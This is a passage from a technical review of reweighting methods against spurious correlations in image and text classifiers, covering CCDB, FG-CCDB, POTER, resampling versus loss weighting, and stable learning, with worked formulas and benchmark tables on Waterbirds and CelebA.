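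Errors in the predicted labels may be a better reason for strong weights, because overweighting the suspected minority examples partly makes up for the ordinary ones mixed in with them. If only 36 of the 56 images in the predicted cell for waterbirds on land belong there, as estimated earlier, and the cell for landbirds on water is equally accurate, the formula for exact matching would leave 82% of the landbird weight and 48% of the waterbird weight on land. Much of the shortcut would remain. The printed formula would put 44% of the landbird weight and 63% of the waterbird weight on land, which reverses the shortcut but reduces the gap between the classes from 34 points to 19.

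This advantage depends on the labels containing about the right amount of error. As the labels become more accurate, the printed formula gets further from balance, while exact matching gets closer to it.

### Results with human group labels

Zhao and Zhang also ran FG-CCDB with human labels (FG-CCDB-sup) to separate the effect of the weighting rule from that of label quality. They compared it with Group DRO, which raises the weight of the group with the highest loss, and with DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data. They also tested all three methods with predicted labels. The figures below are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, and accuracy on an unbiased test set for the other two datasets, where 5% of training images are bias-conflicting.

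| Method | Labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | human | 91.40% | 88.90% | 84.20% | 57.32% |
| Group DRO | predicted | 88.47% | 85.21% | 84.07% | 55.73% |
| DFR | human | 92.90% | 88.30% | – | – |
| DFR | predicted | 91.49% | 85.87% | – | – |
| FG-CCDB | human | 91.76% | 89.09% | 98.26% | 78.53% |
| FG-CCDB | predicted | 90.56% | 89.22% | 98.21% | 78.06% |

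With human labels, the three methods perform similarly on the two-class datasets. DFR is about a point better than FG-CCDB on Waterbirds, and FG-CCDB leads by less than a point on CelebA. Small differences on Waterbirds may be unreliable, because Zhao and Zhang list an average accuracy of 91.54% for FG-CCDB with human labels. That is lower than its worst-group accuracy, which is impossible if both figures describe the same models on the same test images.

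On the ten-class datasets, FG-CCDB scores 14 and 21 points higher than Group DRO. The gaps are about as large when both methods use the same predicted labels, so better labels can't explain them. Group DRO may do worse because it tracks a hundred groups, ninety of which together contain only 5% of the images. It adjusts its weights during training as the losses of these small groups change, while FG-CCDB fixes its weights in advance.

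Replacing human labels with predicted ones also hurts FG-CCDB less than Group DRO. FG-CCDB loses 1.2 points on Waterbirds and none on CelebA, while Group DRO loses between 3 and 4 points on each. A predicted cell that contains misplaced or mislabelled images may keep a high loss for a long time, and Group DRO would then raise the cell's weight further.

FG-CCDB's good results could come from fixed weights in general, though Zhao and Zhang take the results as support for their more aggressive weighting over simple group balancing. Neither comparison method uses fixed weights that give all groups equal influence, and the table has no version of FG-CCDB without the extra division. Exact matching might therefore do as well or better.

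The Waterbirds result with human labels is especially hard to reconcile with the printed formula. Perfect labels should produce the full reversal, with 98% of the waterbird weight on images with land backgrounds, yet worst-group accuracy was slightly higher than with predicted labels. Either the experiments used different weights, or the classifier performed well despite a strong shortcut in the opposite direction. The second is possible because the network starts from ImageNet pretraining and may already recognise the birds. Zhao and Zhang also keep the version of each model with the best worst-class accuracy on validation data. Backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are balanced, so this selection disfavours a reversed shortcut as much as the original one.

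## Matching each class to a small annotated reference set

CCDB and FG-CCDB both take their target from the biased training set. A small validation set with known groups can serve as the target instead. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called POTER. POTER also computes weights class by class, but it compares each class's training images with correctly labelled validation images of the same class. It needs no biased model.

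### From reference images to weights

The reference set is a mixture of validation groups,

$$\mu_{\text{ref}}=\sum_g \rho_g\,\hat P_g,$$

where $\hat P_g$ is the distribution of the validation examples in group $g$ and $\rho_g$ is that group's share. In their standard setting, Jo and colleagues use only bias-conflicting groups. For Waterbirds, this means 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land. The weights then take five steps:

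1. Run a network pretrained on ImageNet over the training and reference images, and store the feature vectors $\phi(x)$.
2. In each class, find the cheapest way to turn the training distribution into the reference distribution. This is an optimal transport problem. Each of the $n_k$ training images starts with a mass of $1/n_k$, each of the $m_k$ reference images must receive $1/m_k$, and moving one unit of mass from image $i$ to image $j$ costs $\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x'_j)\|^2$.
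3. Compute the dual potential $f_i$ of each training image, which is the rate at which the total cost would rise if that image had more mass.
4. Give the image a weight proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal.
5. Rescale the weights so that every class has the same total, cap the largest ones, and draw training examples in proportion to the result.

A high potential means the training set has too much mass in that region. Suppose a class has nine images on water and one on land, the reference set is half water and half land, and the transport cost between water and land is one per unit of mass. Then 40% of the mass has to move from water to land. Shifting weight from a water image to the land image lowers the total transport cost by one per unit of mass, so a water image's potential is one higher than the land image's.

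The distance to the nearest reference image would be zero for all ten images, so it could not distinguish between them. When Jo and colleagues replaced the potentials with these distances on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. Many training images can be close to the same few reference images, whereas optimal transport limits how much training mass can be matched to each reference image.

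The potentials give a direction for the weights but not the right amount. In the ten-image class, the difference would still be one if only six images were on water. The formula in step 4 is the solution to

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i f_i w_i+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,\text{uniform}),$$

which amounts to a single step from equal weights towards the reference set. CCDB takes a thousand steps and tries to reach its target. POTER shouldn't reach its target on Waterbirds, because that would put every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, reversing the shortcut.

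The step size therefore matters a lot. Jo and colleagues set $\tau=\alpha\cdot\mathrm{median}(f)$ and choose $\alpha$ and the cap by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Taken literally, this formula fails because they first centre each class's potentials on their median, which makes the overall median roughly zero. Their code presumably does something slightly different.

### Why transport stays within a class

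The transport cost between images with different labels is infinite. Without this rule, mass from a training image of a waterbird on water could move to a reference image of a landbird on water. The transport cost would be low because the shared background makes the two images similar, so the waterbird image would get a low potential and therefore a large weight, even though it follows the shortcut. With the rule, its mass can only move to reference images of waterbirds, which are all on land, and the training image is far from all of them.

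The rule also splits the problem into a smaller one for each class. Adding a small entropy term makes it possible to use the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative solver. Computing the potentials this way took 0.07 seconds on Waterbirds and 4.5 seconds on CelebA, not counting feature extraction.

### The resulting weights

Jo and colleagues list the mean weight of each group, scaled so that equal weighting would give every image a weight of 1. Multiplying by the group sizes gives each group's share of its class:

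| Group | Mean weight | Share of class, unweighted | Share of class, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.31 | 95% | 48% |
| Landbird on water | 6.32 | 5% | 52% |
| Waterbird on land | 10.19 | 5% | 22% |
| Waterbird on water | 1.87 | 95% | 78% |
| Non-blond women | 0.93 | 52% | 74% |
| Non-blond men | 0.35 | 48% | 26% |
| Blond women | 2.41 | 94% | 76% |
| Blond men | 12.68 | 6% | 24% |

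On CelebA, the weights almost remove the link between gender and hair colour. Men have 26% of the weight in one class and 24% in the other, although their marginal share is 42%. Some of the shortcut remains on Waterbirds, where the background carries about 0.05 bits of information about the label, down from 0.54 before weighting.

Weights also vary widely within a group. The middle half of the waterbirds on land have weights between 0.91 and 16.07, so about a quarter of this rare group has less weight than an average training image. Among waterbirds on water, a picture with some land in the background gets more weight than one with only open water. Group DRO and FG-CCDB give every member of a group or cell the same weight, so they can't separate these cases.

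After weighting, POTER needs only one ordinary training run. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.9% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 71.0% on the sixteen-group version of CivilComments. Among the compared methods that use group labels only for validation, POTER scored highest on Waterbirds and CelebA, but two others did better on CivilComments, with 72.5% and 72.9%.

### Earlier uses of optimal transport

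Before POTER, Zhao and colleagues' CCDB chose weights by minimising a 2-Wasserstein distance, which is defined by optimal transport. Jo and colleagues do not cite this work, and write that, to their knowledge, POTER is the first reweighting method based on optimal transport for spurious correlations. POTER may well be the first to turn dual potentials into training weights for this purpose, since CCDB uses a formula for Gaussians and never computes transport between individual images.

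*Learning to Re-weight Examples with Optimal Transport for Imbalanced Classification* (2022) applies much the same idea to class sizes, learning weights that bring a training set close to a small set with equally sized classes. *Adversarial Reweighting Guided by Wasserstein Distance for Bias Mitigation* (2023) similarly uses the distance between majority and minority demographic groups, and proves that if the groups' features are close, the classifier's predictions for them are close too. The use of dual potentials to score training examples comes from LAVA, a 2023 method for valuing data and finding mislabelled or poisoned examples.

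### What wrong labels do to the weights

A landbird on land that is mislabelled "waterbird" has a background that is rare in its recorded class, so matching the marginal gives it a large weight. CCDB probably shares this weakness because, according to Zhao and colleagues, its optimal weights emphasise examples that are scarce in their own class and lie where other classes are dense. They did not test CCDB with added label noise, so the shared weakness is an inference from the weighting rule.

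Reweighting could greatly increase the influence of mislabelled images. If 10% of all Waterbirds training labels were flipped at random, the images on land labelled as waterbirds would include about 350 landbirds and 50 waterbirds. Landbirds would make up 27% of all images labelled as waterbirds. Weights that matched the class's backgrounds to their proportions in the whole training set would raise the landbirds' share of the class's weight to 65%. CCDB's clipping wouldn't prevent this, since the match needs a weight ratio of only about seven and the limit is about 20. The weights that Zhao and Zhang compute for FG-CCDB would have the same problem.

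Methods that look for examples with a high loss have a similar weakness, because mislabelled and bias-conflicting images both tend to have a high loss. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) shows an extreme case. In its version of coloured MNIST, every image of a digit has that digit's colour, but some labels are random, so the only images that conflict with the shortcut are mislabelled. *Learning from Failure*, which gives extra weight to images that a biased model gets wrong, collapsed after a few iterations, while the other debiasing methods in the test performed well.

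In POTER, the reference images for the waterbird class show actual waterbirds. A landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird has the same kind of background as a real waterbird on land but shows the wrong bird, so it is further from the reference set than the real waterbird and should get less weight. Jo and colleagues show one such mislabelled image, which has a high potential.

This works only if the features describe the bird. If they contained only the background, a landbird on land and a waterbird on land would look the same, and both would get a large weight. So POTER needs the core features that CCDB's first stage is meant to suppress. It can use them safely because the information about what should change within a class comes from the reference set, not the feature extractor. The choice of extractor made a modest difference on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.0% with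 features from a network trained on the biased data and 87.9% with features from SigLIP 2, a model pretrained on images and text.

### Accuracy with noisy training labels

For random noise across the whole training set, Jo and colleagues switch to a reference set with equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images in each class. They don't explain why, but it is probably because a reference set of only waterbirds on land would favour the many mislabelled landbirds on land over correctly labelled waterbirds on water. Someone using POTER would therefore need some idea of what kind of noise to expect.

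The table gives worst-group accuracy when each training label has the stated chance of being wrong:

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 15.1% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
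| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the first model predicts poorly. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. Group DRO does badly even though it has group labels for the training set. If those groups are based on the recorded class labels, then with 30% label noise, 96% of the images in the "waterbirds on land" group are landbirds, so a high loss in that group mostly reflects wrong labels.

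At 30% noise, POTER is 16 points ahead of KNN-RAD on Waterbirds and 8 points ahead on CelebA. END, from *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022), uses the model's uncertainty to find examples without the shortcut. It trails POTER by only 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, where END's results have a standard deviation of 3 points. With clean labels, POTER leads END by about 8 points on both datasets. Jo and colleagues took the figures for END and *Just Train Twice* from the END paper and did not rerun those methods.

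On CivilComments with 30% noise, POTER reached 63.1%, about the same as AFR (63.3%) and KNN-RAD (62.9%). Jo and colleagues point out that the main imbalance in this dataset is between toxic and non-toxic comments, and balancing the classes already deals with much of it.

They also tested noise that affects only the minority groups. With 60% of the minority labels flipped, just 3% of all Waterbirds training labels are wrong, but only about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep the right label. As the noise in these groups rose from 10% to 60%, worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

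| Dataset | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.1% → 7.5% | 90.0% → 78.3% |
| CelebA | 79.4% → 63.7% | 90.6% → 84.8% |

Correcting labels from neighbours depends on most neighbours having the right label. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), which studies this kind of correction, assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, and that this chance is below one half. Neither assumption holds here. If a waterbird on land is mislabelled as a landbird, POTER compares it with reference images of landbirds on water. Both the bird and the background differ, so the image should get very little weight.

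This kind of noise would probably harm CCDB's weights less than random noise would. A waterbird on land mislabelled "landbird" fits the shortcut, so matching the marginal would reduce its weight. The main damage would be the loss of correctly labelled minority images.

### What the reference set has to provide

POTER depends on a representative validation set with correct class labels and known groups. Jo and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave open what to do when a group is missing from the validation set.

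The reference set can be small. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 89.8% with a tenth of the usual 599 images, only about 13 of which would be waterbirds on land. However, Jo and colleagues changed no other settings, so they presumably still used the full validation set of 1,199 images to choose $\alpha$, the cap and the final model.

The reference set can also contain errors. Flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered accuracy only to 82.5%, even though about 60% of the reference images labelled as waterbirds then showed landbirds. This test added no noise to the training labels, so it doesn't show what happens when both sets have unreliable labels.

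In another test, they ignored the group labels, used the whole validation set as the reference, and chose settings by average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3%. But the Waterbirds validation set already has balanced backgrounds, so nobody had to select groups for the reference set. If the validation images came from the same source as the training data, about 95% of each class would have the usual background, and the potentials would lead to little change in the weights. Only about 14 of the 1,199 images would be waterbirds on land. With group labels, those 14 might be enough for a reference set, but not for choosing settings.

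## Training the final classifier on unequal weights

Once every training example has a weight, CCDB no longer needs the biased model. In CCDB's third stage, Zhao and colleagues train a new classifier with ERM on the weighted data. They use the weights to set how often a sampler draws each example, because this performed better than multiplying each example's loss by its weight. They give no figures for this comparison. Zhao and Zhang also use a sampler for FG-CCDB.

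### Drawing examples or multiplying the loss

On average, resampling the examples by weight and weighting their losses push the classifier in the same direction. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) attribute the advantage of resampling to lower noise. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each training step from a small batch, and this estimate varies more when the loss is weighted.

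With exact matching on Waterbirds, waterbirds on land have 37% of the total weight. A sampler would put about 95 of them in a batch of 256. With loss weighting, a batch would contain three on average, each with its loss multiplied by 32, and about one batch in twenty would contain none. If every image produced a gradient of the same size, the mean squared gradient of a single draw would be larger under loss weighting by a factor of

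$$\sum_g \frac{a_g^2}{f_g}\approx 12.5,$$

where $f_g$ is group $g$'s share of the images and $a_g$ its share of the weight.

An and colleagues show with a one-parameter example how this noise can change the outcome. One group's loss is lowest at $\theta=-1$ and the other's at $\theta=1$. The second group should count for 60% of the total, so $\theta=1$ is the better solution, but it supplies only 10% of the data and therefore needs a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, a draw from this group moves $\theta$ by three times its distance from 1. It overshoots and ends up twice as far away on the other side. The other 90% of draws leave it where it is, so each step multiplies the expected squared distance by

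$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times 4=1.3,$$

and $\theta$ drifts away from the better solution. A sampler draws the second group 60% of the time with no extra weight, and each such draw halves the distance. The factor is then $0.4\times 1+0.6\times 0.25=0.55$, and $\theta$ settles at 1.

A lower learning rate prevents the overshooting, but An and colleagues found that loss weighting can still favour the worse solution if the imbalance is large enough, because there is more noise around the better one. They also trained a small network to predict which bank customers would accept an offer, using data with about eight refusals for every acceptance. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with loss weighting and 0.952 with resampling. CCDB's batches of 256 and its learning rate of 0.00001 on Waterbirds should reduce the noise,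 so the sampler's advantage there may be smaller than in the one-parameter example.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

A more basic objection to both options is that the effect of the weights fades as training continues in networks large enough to fit every training example, as Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*. A small model has to make mistakes somewhere, and the weights influence where, but a large enough network can fit the training data without making any.

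They took the idea from a proof by Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers. An example's margin $m$ is positive when the classifier gets it right and grows with the classifier's confidence. For large margins, the usual classification loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

Weighting an example has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount from its margin. With exact matching, a waterbird on land has 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, so it needs a margin 4.1 higher to have the same loss. This matters when margins are around 5. But once the classifier gets every example right, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its parameters, which increases the margins. When they are around 100, a difference of 4.1 hardly affects the decision boundary. The boundary approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest training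 examples. That boundary depends only on where the examples are, so drawing some of them more often doesn't change it either.

Byrd and Lipton tested the effect of class weights on deep networks that distinguished cats from dogs, using weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relation between the two. The networks started to converge only long after they had fitted all the training images. BERT, a pretrained language model, needed more than 100 epochs for the effect to fade on a paraphrase task, compared with the three or four people normally use.

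Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, applied the argument to shortcuts by weighting all groups equally and varying the size of the model. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while the error exceeded 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on random combinations of pretrained features. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% once the classifier could fit every training image. The large models classified blond men and waterbirds on land perfectly in training but did worst on these groups in testing.

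Their explanation is that training favours the solution that requires the least memorisation. A classifier that uses the background has to memorise only the few images that conflict with it. One that uses the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to recognise, whatever the background. If the background is the clearer signal and conflicting images are rare, using the background requires less memorisation. In simulations, when they made the shortcut noisy enough and left the core feature unchanged, larger models no longer had a higher worst-group error.

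*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the objection to weights that change during training, as in Group DRO. For a linear model with squared loss, every update is a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, training from a given starting point can reach only one solution that fits all the labels. The weights affect the path to this solution but not the solution itself. In a demonstration with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO all ended with the same parameters.

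They proved a similar result for very wide neural networks, provided that the example weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small enough. The proof assumes that training continues indefinitely and that the network is wide enough for a linear approximation to stay accurate, so it doesn't show that a pretrained network loses the effect of the example weights after 2,000 steps.

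### What preserves their effect

Limiting training time is one way to keep the weights effective. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, use the same tendency towards wide margins to explain why the weights' effect fades as training continues. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the weights' effect on generalisation after a finite number of steps depends on how they change the margins and how well they balance the training and target distributions.

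*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill et al., 2024) studies the effect of training length when weights only equalise the classes. It compares sampling smaller classes more often, multiplying their loss, and deleting examples from larger classes. With long training, the first two methods overfitted the heavily weighted minority images, and worst-group accuracy fell to the level of ERM or below. CCDB also uses a sampler, and its weights are more unequal, so it could be at least as prone to this overfitting.

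Deleting examples avoids the problem because it changes which images the network has to fit. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network then had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and larger models did better on the worst group instead of worse. But deletion by class alone can remove useful minority images. Randomly reducing the 3,682 landbirds in Waterbirds to 1,113 would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues found that this can greatly reduce accuracy on that group. They propose mixture balancing, which deletes fewer examples from the larger class and samples the smaller one more often to make up the difference. They also found that increasing model size from 3 million to over 100 million parameters can greatly improve worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable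 balancing method. With an unsuitable method, the worst-group accuracy of large models collapsed on CivilComments.

Regularisation can also help. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters preserved some of the weights' effect, probably because it stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve it. Zhai and colleagues showed that a penalty helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. CCDB's penalty coefficient on Waterbirds is 0.0001. With plain gradient descent at CCDB's learning rate, this penalty would shrink the parameters by about two parts in a million over the whole run, so it is unlikely to make much difference.

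Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, is more relevant. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, residual networks still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs only if they used it. CCDB uses residual networks with batch normalisation for Waterbirds, CelebA and corrupted CIFAR-10. Byrd and Lipton don't know why it helps, so it is hard to say how much protection it offers.

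CCDB therefore relies mainly on stopping early, but it makes more passes through some datasets than others. It draws 512,000 images in 2,000 steps for both CelebA and Waterbirds, which is about three passes through the CelebA training set but 107 through the Waterbirds one. On CivilComments, it trains BERT for ten epochs, which is more than usual but far fewer than the 100 or more it took for the effect to disappear on Byrd and Lipton's paraphrase task. Zhao and colleagues also keep the model with the highest validation accuracy, which can protect against a later decline if it shows up on the validation data.

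### The effective sample size on Waterbirds

Even if the weights remain effective, they make the classifier depend on fewer images. If all $n_g$ images in a group have the same weight, and the group's share of the total weight is $a_g$, the effective sample size becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\left(\sum_g\frac{a_g^2}{n_g}\right)^{-1}.$$

For exact matching with the true groups, this gives

$$\left(\frac{0.371^2}{3498}+\frac{0.129^2}{184}+\frac{0.371^2}{56}+\frac{0.129^2}{1057}\right)^{-1}\approx 385.$$

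The term for the 56 waterbirds on land makes up 94% of the sum, so these images account for nearly all of the reduction from 4,795. The next table compares this result with those for other weights. The last column gives the average number of times the sampler would draw each waterbird on land in 512,000 draws.

| Weights | Weight share of waterbirds on land | Effective sample size | Draws per waterbird on land |
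|---|---|---|---|
| All images equal | 1.2% | 4,795 | 107 |
| Minority images ten times the rest of their class | 17% | about 1,200 | about 1,600 |
| All groups equal | 25% | about 650 | about 2,300 |
| Exact matching | 37% | about 385 | about 3,400 |
| FG-CCDB formula as printed | 70% | about 109 | about 6,400 |

The second row approximates the weights that CCDB learned. The last row assumes true group labels and a training run as long as CCDB's. Errors in FG-CCDB's predicted groups would change its figures.

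*FOSSIL* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound, proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, on the gap between validation loss and expected loss. If the same scaling applied here, reducing the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ from 4,795 to 385 would make the bound 3.5 times as large, and reducing it to 109 would make it 6.6 times as large. These figures are only a rough guide, because the bound comes from a different weighting method and a pretrained network doesn't have to learn to recognise birds from these images alone.

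The more specific danger is that the network memorises the 56 waterbirds on land. It could learn that a particular bird in front of particular trees is a waterbird without learning to ignore the trees. Once it classifies such an image with high confidence, the image's loss and gradient are close to zero, so the gradient stays small even when multiplied by a large weight. The image then does little to reduce the network's reliance on the background, while images it classifies less confidently can still increase that reliance.

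Zhao and colleagues crop and flip the training images at random, so the network rarely trains on the same picture twice. This makes memorisation harder but doesn't add new birds or backgrounds. With CCDB's approximate weights, the network would train on each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 1,600 times, compared with about 70 times for each image of a blond man in CelebA. Yet CCDB and FG-CCDB both reach a worst-group accuracy of about 90% on Waterbirds, so the selected models must have learned more than how to recognise those 56 images.

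Very unequal weights may also help when training is limited. With FG-CCDB's printed weights, the sampler would draw each landbird on land only about five times in 512,000 draws. This resembles deleting much of the majority group, because the network has little chance to fit those images closely. This may partly explain why strong weights work better in practice than the theory for unlimited training suggests. However, the waterbirds on land would be even easier to memorise.

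### Choosing a model without group labels

Worst-group validation accuracy is the natural measure for choosing which version of the classifier to keep, but it requires group labels. Zhao and colleagues keep the version with the highest average validation accuracy. Zhao and Zhang use worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class, which requires only class labels.

To support their choice, Zhao and colleagues plot accuracy during training on corrupted CIFAR-10, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Average and worst-group validation accuracy follow similar trends, and both peak when worst-group test accuracy is relatively high. The researchers conclude that either average accuracy or worst-class accuracy on a class-balanced validation set is suitable for choosing a model.

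On Waterbirds, however, the choice is easy because the validation set has balanced backgrounds, with 467 landbirds and 133 waterbirds on each. The next table compares the ERM classifier from the first section with a hypothetical one that is right 92% of the time in every group. Both are assumed to be as accurate on validation images as on test images in each group.

| Validation set | Measure | ERM | 92% in every group |
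|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, balanced backgrounds | Average accuracy | 85.9% | 92% |
| Waterbirds, balanced backgrounds | Worst-class accuracy | 84.5% | 92% |
| Same group shares as training | Average accuracy | 97.3% | 92% |
| Same group shares as training | Worst-class accuracy | 95.1% | 92% |

When the validation set has balanced backgrounds, the better classifier scores higher on both measures. If it has the same bias as the training set, ERM scores higher on both, even though its worst-group accuracy is only 72.6%. Worst-class accuracy corrects for unequal class sizes but not for unequal group sizes within a class.

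Some methods retrain only a network's last layer on held-out data. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, reports that these methods improve worst-group accuracy mainly because the held-out data has a better balance of groups, even when they don't use group labels.

The CelebA validation set is a harder test because only 182 of its 19,867 photographs show blond men. Raising accuracy on them from 47% to 85% would add about 0.3 points to average accuracy and 2.3 points to accuracy on the blond class. Worst-class accuracy is therefore more sensitive to this group, but selecting by it can still favor a model that does worse on blond men. A model that is right on 95% of blond women and 50% of blond men scores 92.3% on the class, while one that is right on 90% and 85% scores 89.7%. If blond is the worst class for both models, selecting by worst-class accuracy would choose the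 first.

For coloured MNIST and corrupted CIFAR-10, the validation sets are as biased as the training sets. With 0.5% bias-conflicting images, a classifier that recognises only the colour or the corruption would score 99.5% on the validation set. The training curve for corrupted CIFAR-10 suggests that average accuracy can still identify a good stopping point. This may be because the candidate checkpoints all come from the same run on reweighted data, where the shortcut is less useful, so they differ mainly in how much they have learned overall.

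Using average accuracy to choose between runs is riskier. Reducing CCDB's clipping limit $T$ to zero would remove the weighting within each class and leave only class balancing. On a biased validation set, that setting could easily score higher than one that makes the classifier ignore the shortcut. The curves come from runs in which $T$ and the other settings were already fixed, so they support using average accuracy to decide when to stop training, but not to choose how strongly to reweight.

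## How global reweighting differs

CCDB and FG-CCDB weight examples separately within each class. Many other methods set one collection of weights over the whole dataset. Stable learning uses such weights to make all features independent of one another, without using the labels. Other methods give extra weight to examples that a model gets wrong, or choose the weights that perform best on a validation set.

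### Making all features independent

Stable learning aims to remove the correlation between core and spurious features. If a bird's shape and its background are unrelated, a model that has learned the shape gains nothing from the background. Because there are no labels for which features are core, these methods try to remove the correlations among all features.

Decorrelated weighting regression (DWR) works on pairs of features. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, give its objective as

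$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}_w(X_i,X_j)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_w$ is the covariance of two features in the weighted data. A covariance of zero rules out only a linear relation. SRDO, another method, aims for full independence with the weight

$$w(X)=\frac{P(X_1)P(X_2)\cdots P(X_d)}{P(X_1,X_2,\ldots,X_d)}.$$

To estimate this ratio, SRDO shuffles each feature separately across the examples and trains a classifier to tell shuffled examples from real ones. Permutation weighting is similar but breaks only the link between label and shortcut.

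If Waterbirds had only two features, the kind of bird and the background, SRDO would multiply the weight of a waterbird on land by 14.7, the same factor that matching the marginal gives. The two approaches agree in this case because the only core feature coincides with the label. They differ when there are several core features or the label contains errors.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, extended the idea to deep networks with a method called StableNet. It passes each feature through random cosine functions (random Fourier features),

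$$h(x)=\sqrt{2}\cos(\omega x+\phi),$$

with $\omega$ from a standard normal distribution and $\phi$ uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. The weights then minimise the squared covariances between the transformed versions of every pair of features. A feature and its square can have zero covariance, but random cosines of them usually don't, so this also detects curved relations. Five functions per feature are enough, according to Zhang and colleagues. For 128 features, that means about 203,000 covariances.

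StableNet takes its features from the network it is training, so the features change at every step and the example weights must change with them. Recomputing them for the whole dataset each time would take too much computation, so StableNet adds a few saved groups of features and weights to the current batch, adjusts only the current batch's weights, and then blends that batch into the saved groups. Some groups change slowly and retain information from older batches, while others mostly reflect recent ones. The blending averages the features of unrelated images, so the saved groups probably describe the dataset only roughly. CCDB avoids this problem because its biased features stay fixed.

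### What independence achieves with unlimited data

Xu and colleagues proved that these weights can identify the right features. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of features $S$ that predicts the outcome as well, on average, as all the features together:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y|S]=\mathbb{E}[Y|X].$$

The remaining features $V$ are unstable. The theorem concerns weighted least squares, which fits a linear model to the weighted data. With infinite data and weights that make all features fully independent, every unstable feature gets a coefficient of zero, even if the true relation between $S$ and $Y$ is not linear.

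The reason is short. If the weighted features are independent and have a mean of zero, the coefficient of an unstable feature $V_i$ is

$$\beta_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_w[V_iY]}{\mathbb{E}_w[V_i^2]}.$$

The expected value of $Y$ depends only on $S$, and $V_i$ is independent of $S$, so the numerator equals $\mathbb{E}_w[V_i]\,\mathbb{E}_w[Y]=0$. Xu and colleagues proved that, for each stable feature, some suitable weights give it a non-zero coefficient. In rare cases, the weights can still miss a stable feature because its relation to the outcome has no linear part.

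The theorem assumes that the relation between features and outcome is the same in training and testing, and that every combination of feature values can occur. Photographs of birds are unlikely to meet the second condition, since no bird has a duck's bill and a sparrow's feet. The theorem also covers only linear models, not deep networks that can fit every training example however the examples are weighted.

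Weights that depend only on the features don't change the probability of each label given the features. This is an advantage when some labels are randomly wrong, because those errors can't produce the reversed shortcut from the earlier example, where the weights matched each recorded class to the marginal.

### The cost in data

Full independence greatly reduces the effective sample size because it also removes harmless correlations. For example, webbed feet and a flat bill tend to occur together, and both help to identify a duck. Suppose two such features are each present in half the examples and agree 95% of the time. Making them independent reduces the effective sample size to 19% of the dataset. Making a second, unrelated pair like this independent as well would reduce it to 3.6%.

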